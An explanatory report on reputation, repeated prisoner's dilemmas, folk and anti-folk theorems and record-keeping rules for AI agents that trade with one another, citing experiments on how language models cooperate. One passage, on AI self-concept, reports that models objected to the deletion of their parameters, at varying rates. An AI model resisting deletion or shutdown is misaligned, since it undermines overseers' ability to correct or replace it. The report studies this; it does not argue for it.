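# Reputation and the exclusion of defectors among AI agents with persistent identities

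## Cooperation between agents that may meet again

AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on someone's behalf, have begun to buy, sell and negotiate with one another, often as strangers, and a stranger may cheat. Traders have long used reputation to deter cheating. They remember who cheated, tell others, and refuse to deal with the cheat again. Game theorists have worked out when the threat of being refused makes honesty the self-interested choice, starting with the case of two parties who may or may not meet again.

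Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders a batch of components and the supplier's agent asks for the money in advance. Once the purchasing agent pays, the supplier's agent can either ship the goods or keep the money and ship nothing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes emerging marketplaces with AI agents on both sides of the deal. If the two agents will never trade again, and no court or platform steps in, a supplier that cares only about profit keeps the money. A purchasing agent that foresees this does not pay, and a sale that both sides wanted does not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a similar example of a buyer who has paid for a car but not yet received the title. It also describes the same reasoning in David Hume's example of two farmers who each lose a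 harvest because neither trusts the other to return a day's help.

### The game played once

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. (When one side pays before the other delivers, the players move in turn, but the outcome for self-interested players is the same.) *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in games of this kind, uses the payoffs below, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell. In this report, "the standard game" means the game with these payoffs.

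| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player that cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 2. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Game theorists call defection the dominant strategy, and an agent can work this out from its own payoffs without knowing anything about its partner. If both agents reason this way, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

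Tewolde and colleagues told six current language models to maximise their own points and put neutral labels on the actions. In games played once, five of the models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Because of the instruction to maximise points, the experiment mainly shows that the models can find the self-interested move. It is weaker evidence of what they would do without that instruction. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to the meta-analyses that Affonso cites.

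Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the standard game played once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In games with several moves, this definition allows players to rely on threats that they would never carry out. For example, a buyer might threaten to stop buying forever after one missed delivery, even though it would do better to resume trade once cheated. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points after a defection that the strategies did not call for.

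### Playing again with the same partner

When the same two agents play repeatedly, their choices depend on how much they value future rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can represent either the agents' patience or the probability that there will be another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash pointed out this equivalence in the early 1950s, in comments on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. If δ is the probability of another round, the expected total number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two at δ = 1/2 and five at δ = 0.8.

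In the same comments Nash described a strategy of permanent retaliation, which game theorists now call grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose both agents play it. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 2 in every round, and the whole stream is worth 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects earns 3 now and 1 in every round after that, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). So defecting gains 1 today and loses 1 in each later round, and those later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

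δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

For agents that care about all rounds equally, an even chance of meeting again is enough.

The threshold rises with the gain from cheating and falls with the losses that follow. If an agent that cheats gains g once and loses l in every later round, cooperation needs δ ≥ g/(g + l). *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) works through a game in which a cheat gains 6 and then loses at least 4 a round, which puts the threshold at 0.6. In the purchasing case, an unusually large prepaid order raises g without changing l. A supplier that is reliable on small orders may therefore have good reason to take the payment for a large one and disappear.

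A cheated agent will retaliate forever if it expects the other to do the same, because defecting is the best response to a partner that always defects. Grim trigger is therefore subgame-perfect at δ ≥ 1/2. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, generally is not. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns cheating each other, each alternating between payoffs of 3 and 0. The one whose turn it is to punish could forgive instead and earn 2 a round. In the standard game it prefers this whenever δ is above 1/2, so agents patient enough to cooperate generally prefer forgiving to punishing. Grim trigger's threat is credible, but it never forgives, so a single parcel lost in the post ends the trade for good.

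Patience does not guarantee cooperation either, because two agents that always defect are in equilibrium at any δ. The threshold marks where cooperation becomes possible, and this does seem to matter in experiments. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many studies with human subjects and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. Among the six language models tested by Tewolde and colleagues, the average payoff in the standard game rose from 1.10 in single play to 1.77 per round in repeated play at δ = 0.8, where full cooperation yields 2.

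### A known last round

This cooperation depends on the agents not knowing when their interaction will end. Suppose the supply contract covers exactly ten deliveries and both agents know it. In round ten, neither agent can be punished later, so they face the standard game played once, and both defect. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so the threat of retaliation deters neither of them and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight and to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, shows that defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the agents are. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed that the argument holds even if the agents don't know the exact last round, as long as both know some upper limit on the number of rounds and each knows that the other knows it.

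Few players follow backward induction all the way to defecting in every round. Affonso ran 25 language models through ten-round games in which the prompt stated the length. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one, stayed above 54% through round nine, and fell to zero in round ten, which matches only the first step of backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, when human subjects typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. This matches the prediction, but Affonso reads it as a sign that the model treats each round separately, which requires no induction. A buyer with a ten-delivery contract and a supplier that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro would do well to hold back the last payment.

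Game theory can explain cooperation that collapses only at the end. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks its partner might be committed to tit-for-tat, both can find it worthwhile to cooperate until shortly before the last round, because each benefits from keeping the other's good opinion until then. Affonso finds Gemini 3 Pro's pattern consistent with this. The models' written reasoning also fits, since it often uses the words "trust" and "reputation" through round nine and "strategic" and "defect" in round ten.

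Players can reason backward from the last round only if they know which round it is. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had models play fifteen rounds, with a prompt that gave the current round number but not the total. Cooperation averaged between 89 and 95% through round fifteen. The first version of the paper scored this against backward induction. A later version withdrew the comparison, rightly, because the models did not know which round was last.

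Hiding which exchange will be the last can help sustain cooperation, and so can keeping a record of how agents behave. A supplier's tenth delivery to a customer may be their last exchange, but the supplier still has something to lose if its next customers can find out whether the delivery arrived.

### When partners change

Under direct reciprocity, two fixed partners each respond to how the other has treated them. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent helps those who helped others, and may refuse to help an agent that never harmed it. Punishment by third parties, or community enforcement, is useful in a large market because retaliation by the cheated party alone is a weak threat. Berker and Conitzer describe "serial defectors", who cheat one partner and then move on to another who knows nothing about them. They think the danger is greater among AI agents such as trading bots, which may be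 able to conceal their identities more easily than people can.

Under indirect reciprocity, δ also becomes the chance of playing again with anybody, rather than with the same partner. A supplier that sees each customer once a year has a low δ with each, but it will almost certainly have some customer tomorrow. If that customer knows about today's delivery, future business again gives the supplier a strong reason to cooperate.

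Language models seem to do worse when their partners change than when they keep the same one. When Tewolde and colleagues changed the partners every round and showed each model what its new partner had done recently, the average payoff in the standard game was 1.41, against 1.77 with fixed partners. The same paper proves that either arrangement can sustain full cooperation among sufficiently patient players. The models punished partners that had just defected by defecting against them at least 80% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, which gives an agent little reason to keep a good record.

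Cooperation also depends on what each agent can observe. Under public monitoring, every agent receives the same information about past play. Under private monitoring, each agent knows only what it observed itself, typically its own dealings, so agents can disagree about who deserves punishment. An agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat may look like a cheat to a bystander that missed the earlier offence. Real systems can mix the two. In the experiments of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), outsiders do not see what an agent did to its partner, but when gossip is switched on, messages about it go into a log that every agent can read, and these messages may be false.

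### What an AI agent is as a player

Game theory usually assumes that a player has one memory and one set of interests. In an AI agent, these are spread across four things. The model is a set of trained weights that thousands of agents may share. The instance is one running copy of the model with its own instructions. Stored memory is usually files outside the model that software feeds back into the prompt. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts.

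*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent named Ada that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model carries nothing over between sessions, so software provides continuity by inserting past sessions that seem relevant and an identity document describing Ada's values and manner of speaking. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the same design could run on a different model. *SemaClaw* (2026) uses one file for the agent's persona, another for its memory and a third layer for the current task. It isolates agents from each other, so even those running in the same process share no memories. Two agents on the same model can therefore know nothing about each other. An agent can also keep its name when its model is replaced, though its conduct may change. Affonso measured cooperation at 50% for GPT-4o Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini.

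What a model identifies with is not settled either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained versions of five models to identify with their weights, with the running instance, or with the weights together with their tools and memory. In four of the five, the version that identified with its weights, tools and memory objected less often to the deletion of its parameters than the version that identified with its weights alone.

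For the theory of reputation, the principal matters most because it receives the payoffs and is usually the one that will trade again. An instance that exists to make one purchase has no next round, so its own δ is zero and a threat of later refusal gives it no reason to cooperate. The company that launched it, however, will be buying again next week. Refusal works as a threat if it would hurt the company and if the agent considers the company's later trade when choosing.

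The threshold of 1/2 assumed that an agent that defects is certain to lose 1 in every later round. If a defection leads to this loss only with probability q, and otherwise is never noticed, the expected loss per round falls to q and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + q). The threshold is 2/3 when q is 1/2, and more than 0.9 when q is 1/10. The value of q depends partly on memory, since later partners must be able to learn what the agent did and must use that information. It also depends on identity, because a record does not harm an agent that can return under a new name. Exit affects the size of the loss, because an agent that can leave a partner it has cheated and find another on equally good terms loses nothing.

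## What the folk theorems show, and what they leave open

The threshold of 1/2 applies to one arrangement in the standard game, where two agents always cooperate and share the gains equally. The folk theorem extends the same reasoning to other repeated games and to unequal splits. It is called a "folk" theorem because game theorists knew the result for years before anyone published a proof. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the version described here, in which every threat must be credible.

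### The theorem

The theorem depends on two definitions. The first is that a pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the outcomes of the one-shot game. In the standard game, the payoffs from those outcomes are (2, 2), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The pair (2.4, 1.2) is feasible because both players can cooperate in 60% of rounds, and the first can defect while the second cooperates in the other 40%. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that both players see a random draw that determines which outcome they should play in each round.

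A payoff is individually rational if it is above the player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to when it responds as well as it can. In the standard game the minimax payoff is 1, because an agent that always defects gets at least 1, and a partner that always defects can keep the agent from getting more.

The two-player theorem covers every feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets more than its minimax payoff. For each such pair, δ has a threshold below 1, above which some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those average payoffs.

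The folk theorems also cover some unattractive deals. Suppose the purchasing agent pays for every order and the supplier's agent ships only 60% of them, with the random draw deciding which. The supplier averages 2.4 per round and the buyer 1.2. If either departs from this arrangement, both defect forever. A buyer that withholds a payment gains 1 and then loses 0.2 in each later round, so it has reason to keep paying only if δ is at least 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. The supplier's threshold is only 0.42. At δ = 0.9, then, this arrangement is an equilibrium, just as honest trade is, and the buyer does better to keep paying even though it gets nothing for 40% of its payments.

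The threat of permanent defection is enough in the standard game because mutual defection is both an equilibrium and the worst punishment available. In other games, the harshest punishment may also hurt the punisher, who might then prefer not to use it. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both players use the harshest punishment against each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the original arrangement. If either player deviates during the punishment, it starts over. Both players go through with it because this is the quickest way back to the better payoffs.

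With three or more players, the theorem also requires the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, it must be possible to reward one player without rewarding all the others equally, since those who carry out a punishment may need a reward for doing so. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a game that fails this condition, in which three players each pick one of two options and all receive 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but then they get 0 too. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff below 1/4. Competing traders normally satisfy the condition because each has its own profits, but three agents that a single company deploys and scores on the same total would not.

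### Many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but it does not predict that they will. Rasmusen (1992) describes it as claiming that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. In the standard game, constant defection is always an equilibrium, and greater patience only adds others. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of 1/2, where constant defection is the only equilibrium below the threshold and many more appear at exactly 1/2. The theory therefore predicts that impatient agents will defect, but it predicts little about what patient agents will do.

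Allowing for the possibility that a player is irrational does not by itself narrow the range of possible outcomes. Kreps and colleagues explained cooperation in games with a known last round by supposing that a player might be committed to tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this conclusion depends on which commitment one assumes. In a long enough two-player game, they can approximate any individually rational payoffs by choosing a suitable kind of irrational player, even if the chance of meeting one is tiny.

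Even with the same records of past conduct, the same market can end up honest or dishonest depending on what its members expect of one another. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, study agents that each have two interactions, first as a junior and then as a senior. A junior that cheats a cooperating partner carries a mark into its second interaction. Some agents are honest by nature, while the rest are strategic and differ in how much they lose when a partner exploits them. Suppose an agent gains 3 from exploiting a partner and 1 from mutual cooperation, and 60% of agents are honest. Li and Lukyanov's formula then gives three equilibria. Strategic juniors with an unmarked partner always cooperate in the first, never cooperate in the second, and cooperate about 24% of the time in the third. The third is a tipping point. If agents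 expect more cooperation than that, their best responses raise it to 100%, and if they expect less, it falls to zero. Raising the honest share to 65% lowers the tipping point to about 6%.

### Cooperation among strangers

In Fudenberg and Maskin's model, every player sees who deviated, but a trader in a large market usually sees only its own dealings. The hardest case is anonymous random matching, where agents meet in random pairs each round and no agent can recognise its partner or find out what the partner did before.

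*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that a strategy now known as contagion can support cooperation even when agents cannot recognize one another. Every agent cooperates until a partner defects against it. From then on it defects against everybody, because it cannot tell which partner cheated. Its later partners do the same, so defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it.

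*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) gives a method for calculating the payoff a defector can expect, based on how often it will still meet cooperators as defection spreads. As an example, suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, play the standard game.

1. In the first round A meets B and defects. A gets 3 and B gets 0. C and D cooperate with each other and notice nothing.
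2. In the second round both A and B defect. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, get 1 each, and nothing spreads. With probability 2/3 A meets C or D, gets another 3, and B meets the remaining agent.
3. Once A and B have met C and D, all four agents have seen a defection. They all defect from the next round on and get 1 each.

On average it takes 2.5 rounds for all four to become defectors, and A cheats two partners along the way. Let V be A's expected total from the second round on, valued at the start of that round. Then

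V = 1/3 × (1 + δV) + 2/3 × (3 + δ/(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth 3 + δV to A and honesty is worth 2/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor and V is the value of A's future interactions after cheating. At δ = 0.6, cheating is worth 5.5 and honesty 5, so A cheats, although two fixed partners could cooperate at that δ. At δ = 0.8, cheating is worth about 8.5 and honesty 10, so A stays honest. Honesty becomes the better choice when δ exceeds about 0.69, or about 0.74 with six agents.

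B must also be willing to punish. After A cheats it, B could go on cooperating to slow the spread of defection and have more cooperators to exploit later. In the standard game, B immediately loses 1 point by doing this, and in the four-agent case the delay is worth less than half a point, so B prefers to defect. In games where B loses little by cooperating with a defector, it might prefer to go on cooperating, and the threat of punishment would no longer deter cheating. Camera and Gioffré treat this loss and the discount factor as the two quantities that determine whether contagion works.

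### Larger populations and mistakes

Contagion takes longer to reach the original cheat in a larger population, so the threat weakens. It weakens slowly because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. The table compares contagion with private grudges, where agents can recognise one another and each retaliates only against agents that cheated it personally. Both columns give the δ needed for full cooperation in the standard game. The contagion figures for 100 or more agents are approximations that assume defection spreads at its average rate.

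| Number of agents | Private grudges | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.965 |

In a market of 1,000, private grudges deter cheating only if agents expect to play about 1,000 rounds, because they meet any particular partner so rarely. With contagion, they need to expect only about 14 rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that, as the population N grows, private grudges support cooperation only if (1 − δ)N goes to zero, while contagion works whenever (1 − δ) log N does.

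Economists often model very large markets as having infinitely many agents. Contagion fails completely in these models because a cheat has no chance of meeting its victim again, or anyone the victim has met or will meet (Pei 2024, *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*). Cooperation then requires agents to have some information about a partner's past.

Contagion deters defection because it spreads quickly, but for the same reason a single mistake can end cooperation. Suppose each of 100 agents defects by accident once in 1,000 rounds, perhaps because a payment times out. The first accident will occur after about ten rounds, and roughly ten rounds later nearly everyone will be defecting permanently.

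Ellison showed that the arrangement need not be so fragile. In his main version, all agents see a public random signal, and on some draws everyone stops punishing and returns to cooperation. An accident then causes only a temporary spell of defection, and cooperation survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient. A trading platform could in principle publish such a signal, though every agent would have to understand it the same way.

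Kandori's and Ellison's contagion results concern the prisoner's dilemma, in which players punish by defecting, which is also what they would choose if there were no future rounds. In other games, agents might be unwilling to carry out the punishment, and for a long time nobody knew how much cooperation anonymous strangers could sustain in those games. In 2020, Joyee Deb, Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky proved a general folk theorem for anonymous random matching. Like the earlier results, it assumes that every player is rational.

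### Agents that always defect

Ellison called the assumption that all players are rational and know each other's strategies "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible" in large populations. A single player that always defected would set off the contagion of defection and keep it going.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, each player is either rational or a "bad type" that always defects, and nobody knows exactly how many bad types there are. They show that in a large anonymous population, rational players almost always defect too, in every equilibrium and at any discount factor δ. Results of this kind are called anti-folk theorems.

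To see why, suppose a market has 10,000 agents and each has an independent 1% chance of being a bad type. There will be about 100 bad types, but there could easily be 95 or 108. If one rational agent switches to defecting in every round, the market behaves exactly as if it had started with one more bad type. Since 101 bad types are about as likely as 100, the others cannot react harshly to the extra defector without often reacting harshly when nobody has deviated. A rational agent can therefore copy the bad types at almost no risk. In equilibrium it must have no incentive to do so, which means bad types cannot earn much more than rational agents. But an agent that defects always earns more than one that cooperates in the same anonymous market, so rational agents can hardly ever cooperate.

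The theorem also gives an upper bound on how often agents cooperate. Let Δ measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the probabilities of the different numbers of bad types change when one more is added. In the standard game with a large population, the share of rounds in which rational agents cooperate is at most about 4Δ. With 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of being bad, Δ is about 0.04, so they cooperate in at most about 16% of rounds. With a million agents, the limit is about 1.6%.

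The argument needs Δ to be small, a condition Sugaya and Wolitzky call a smooth distribution of bad types. If the agents knew that the number of bad types was even, they could detect a single deviation because it would make the number appear odd, though Sugaya and Wolitzky call this case artificial. A more realistic exception is a small market with few bad types. If the average number is one, Δ is about 0.37 and the limit of 4Δ rules nothing out.

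More information about past behaviour would not help. The theorem holds even if every agent sees every action anyone takes. Anonymity in this model means that an agent must choose its action without knowing whom it faces, so it could not tell whether its partner was on a public list of cheats.

If agents can recognise their partners, private grudges still work when some agents are bad types, because each agent stops cooperating with the partners that cheated it. But private grudges need a great deal of patience in a large market. In an earlier draft on the same subject, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) found that observable identities do "not help much". Cooperation remains impossible if N grows so fast relative to the agents' patience that (1 − δ)√N increases without limit. Even when an agent recognises a partner's name, it knows nothing about that partner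 if they have never dealt with each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that communities might split into smaller groups, which would give up some gains from trade.

Agents need a way to act on a stranger's past, and labels can provide one. Kandori's 1992 paper also shows that if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a fixed rule updates the labels, the community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Partners can treat an agent with a bad label differently from everyone else, so they don't need to punish the innocent. This result is also a folk theorem, and universal defection is still an equilibrium when agents have labels.

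Labels must also make bad types worse off. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), Sugaya and Wolitzky drop the assumption of anonymity and allow rewards and punishments aimed at particular players. Cooperation in large populations still fails if the bad types' action guarantees them more than the population's average payoff. In their example of a public good that depends on voluntary contributions, rewarding contributors with money is not enough to get the good provided if some players never contribute. This obstacle disappears in the standard game once every partner knows to defect against an agent that always defects, because that agent then gets only 1 a round while cooperators get close to 2.

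### How well AI agents fit the assumptions

Patience is probably the easiest assumption for AI agents to meet. The discount factor, δ, depends on how many more trades an agent expects, however long they take. If a company's agent makes 200 purchases a week and the company expects to be in business next year, δ per purchase is very close to 1. That would exceed even a contagion threshold of 0.965, provided the agent considers the company's future trades when it chooses.

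A common understanding of the strategy is harder to achieve, because contagion requires every agent to follow the same rule and to expect the others to follow it. Thousands of copies of one model with identical instructions might do so, but agents from different developers, with different instructions, may well not. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested usually defected against partners that had just defected, but contagion requires an agent to cheat innocent strangers because somebody else once cheated it. Few companies seem likely to instruct their purchasing agents to do that.

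Agents that are too forgiving also weaken the threat. Suppose one of the four agents in the earlier example always cooperates, perhaps because its developer trained it to be agreeable. A cheat can then exploit it forever, and the threshold rises from 0.69 to about 0.87. If two of the four always cooperate, a cheat eventually averages 2.33 a round, more than the 2 it would get by being honest, so no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. A developer that makes its agent more forgiving may therefore increase cheating in the market.

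The number of AI agents is always finite, and by the approximation in the table, contagion would still be feasible with a million of them. But the calculation assumes a fixed group in which everyone trades once per round. In an open market, new agents keep arriving, and they start by cooperating because they have not yet seen a defection. A cheat can therefore keep finding new victims after the original population has stopped cooperating.

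The assumption that no agent defects unconditionally is the least plausible. An agent built on a model like GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games, would be close to a bad type. So would a self-interested agent launched for a single purchase. Some agents will also have faulty instructions or dishonest owners. If anyone can launch an agent, nobody will know how many of these are in the market, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem requires that uncertainty. A large open market of anonymous AI agents would probably meet the conditions of the anti-folk theorem better than those of the folk theorem. Honest trade would be in an agent's interest there only if the agent could learn something about a partner before dealing with it and treat a known cheat differently from everyone else.

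## What a record must contain

A record deters cheating only if later partners see it and act on it. Suppose agents play the standard game in a large market, with a new partner every round, and each new partner recognises a habitual defector with probability q. Partners that recognise the defector defect against it, and the others cooperate. An agent that always defects gets 3 in its first round, when nobody knows it. In each later round it gets 1 with probability q and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2q. Over all rounds its average payoff is

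(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × (3 − 2q) = 3 − 2δq.

An agent that always cooperates averages 2, so honesty is worthwhile if δq is at least 1/2. When δ = 0.9, q must be at least 0.56.

This condition is harder to meet than the earlier threshold of 1/(1 + q), which applied to a defection that either becomes known permanently or is never discovered. At q = 1/2, that threshold was 2/3, but here no agent with δ below 1 would stay honest, because half of a cheat's new partners don't know it has cheated and it can exploit each of those.

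If cooperating costs an agent c and is worth b to its partner, the same calculation gives δq ≥ c/b. For very patient agents, this is the rule that q must exceed c/b, known from the work of Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, mathematical biologists who proposed an influential model of indirect reciprocity in 1998. Trades with thin margins need better information. If cooperating costs 80 and is worth 100 to the partner, δq must be at least 0.8, so at δ = 0.9 at least about 89% of partners must recognise a cheat.

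An accurate record can still have a low q. If 75% of agents consult it and they match the name to the right entry 70% of the time, q is about 0.53, which is too low for the standard game at δ = 0.9.

The calculation also assumes that an agent can refuse a known cheat without damaging its own record. Many simple records don't allow this.

### Refusals that look like cheating

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, each agent has an image score that rises when it helps a partner and falls when it declines to. Agents help partners whose scores are high enough. An image score is a first-order record because it reflects what an agent did but not the partner's standing.

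Suppose A has cheated somebody and now meets B, who knows about it. B defects to protect itself and gets 1 instead of 0. B's next partner, C, sees a defection in B's record and can't tell whether B cheated an honest agent or protected itself from one that cheats. So C defects against B, and C's record now has a defection too.

B can anticipate this. A partner's defection lowers an agent's payoff by 2 whatever the agent itself does, so if the new mark makes B's next partner defect with probability q, B expects to lose 2δq. Punishing A gains B 1, but cheating an honest partner brings the same gain and the same expected loss. If 2δq is above 1, B does better to cooperate with everyone, including A, so cheats go unpunished. If it is below 1, B does better to defect against everyone. B is willing to treat good and bad partners differently only if 2δq is exactly 1, and then it is indifferent between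 cooperating and defecting.

In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out that under image scoring, an agent never has a strict incentive to help some partners and refuse others, because a partner's image does not affect the agent's own future payoff.

In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule that avoids this problem. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner who is in good standing. B can refuse A and stay in good standing, so B gains 1 by punishing A and loses nothing. An agent that cheats a partner in good standing still loses future business. But the rule requires a second-order record, which also shows the partner's standing at the time.

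The table compares a two-grade version of image scoring with two rules of this kind, simple standing (Sugden's rule) and stern judging. Stern judging also penalises agents that cooperate with a bad partner.

| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | good | good | good |
| Defected against a good partner | bad | bad | bad |
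| Cooperated with a bad partner | good | good | bad |
| Defected against a bad partner | bad | good | good |

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa studied the 256 possible rules that grade an agent as good or bad, where the grade can depend on the agent's action, its partner's standing and its own standing. They paired each rule with each of the 16 possible ways of choosing whom to help, and searched all 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now called the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and resisted invasion by other strategies. In all eight, an agent earns good standing by cooperating with a good partner, even if its own standing was bad, and earns bad standing by defecting against a good partner. A good agent that defects against a bad partner stays good, whereas under image scoring it would lose standing. The eight differ only in the standing they assign in the three remaining cases: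 when a good agent cooperates with a bad partner, and when a bad agent either cooperates with or defects against another bad agent.

Working out an agent's standing takes a lot of information. To judge B's refusal to cooperate with A, an observer must know whether A was in bad standing, which depends on whether A's victim was in good standing, and so on back through the victim's partners. Clark and colleagues think many societies probably lack this information. A trading platform could avoid tracing this history by storing each agent's current grade and updating it after every deal, as long as agents trust its grades.

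It may be enough to record what both sides did. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that records of both partners' actions can support nearly full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, if agents live long and recording errors are rare. They call these records "second-order", although the records leave out the partner's standing. Agents in good standing cooperate with each other, and both sides defect whenever either is in bad standing. A justified refusal therefore appears in the record as mutual defection, which carries no penalty, whereas cheating appears as one side defecting while the other cooperates. Among online marketplaces, Clark and colleagues class eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order systems, but write that Airbnb offers a form of second-order information, because users can look up the feedback a partner left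 about past partners.

The result for records of actions alone assumes that neither side can commit itself before the other responds, and prepayment breaks that assumption. Suppose a purchasing agent with a bad record pays in advance. If the supplier keeps the money without shipping the goods, the supplier's own record will show a defection against a cooperating partner. It therefore ships, and the purchasing agent's bad record does it no harm. Clark and colleagues show that, in any equilibrium with strict incentives, cooperation breaks down if agents can move first like this. Cooperation survives if the record also shows the partner's standing, because the supplier can then turn down a known cheat without harming its own record.

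### When a list of past actions is enough

First-order records are easier to keep, and they are sufficient in some games, depending on two quantities. G is what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, and L is what it saves by defecting against a defector, both measured in units of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the standard game this unit is 1, so G = 3 − 2 = 1 and L = 1 − 0 = 1. In a variant where the cheated agent gets −1 instead of 0, perhaps because a buyer that paid for nothing also misses its own deadline, G is still 1 but L is 2.

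With a first-order record, a defection does the same damage, F, to an agent's future whoever the partner was. Agents refrain from cheating honest partners if F is more than G, and they are willing to refuse known cheats if F is less than L. Both conditions can hold only if G is less than L. In the variant, G is 1 and L is 2, so F must lie between 1 and 2. In the standard game, G and L are both 1, so no value of F meets both conditions.

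Even in the variant, F can be too large. If one defection brings permanent punishment, F is δ/(1 − δ), which lies between 1 and 2 only for δ between 1/2 and 2/3. Agents more patient than this value a clean record too much to spoil it by punishing anyone. Game theorists get round this by having agents judge a partner only on every Nth round. At δ = 0.9 and N = 4, an agent in round 12 would look only at rounds 8, 4 and so on. The effective discount factor is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is within the range. The method works in a proof, but all agents must share a clock, and independent traders seem unlikely to settle on such a method.

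Satoru Takahashi found another way in 2010, which works in every prisoner's dilemma, including the standard game. His agents are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the standard game, they can cooperate with any partner that cooperated last time and defect with probability 1/(2δ) against one that defected. A defection then gains an agent 1 and loses it 1 in expectation. At δ = 0.9 the probability is 0.56, and an accidental defection leads to only 1.25 further defections on average.

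But indifferent agents have no reason to look at the record. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past costs even a tiny amount. If a registry of AI agents charged a fraction of a cent per query, that would be enough to make the result fail. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, ran an experiment on people with real payments and found that information about partners' past play may not raise cooperation by itself. Their estimates suggest that some subjects always defected.

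Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, test whether cooperation survives when a few committed agents follow a fixed rule whether or not it benefits them. Each agent sees a small random sample of its partner's past actions. If G is greater than L, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives, because an agent gains most by defecting against partners that are likely to cooperate. Those partners tend to be the ones that have rarely defected before, so agents cheat partners with good records and treat an agent that always defects at least as well as an honest one.

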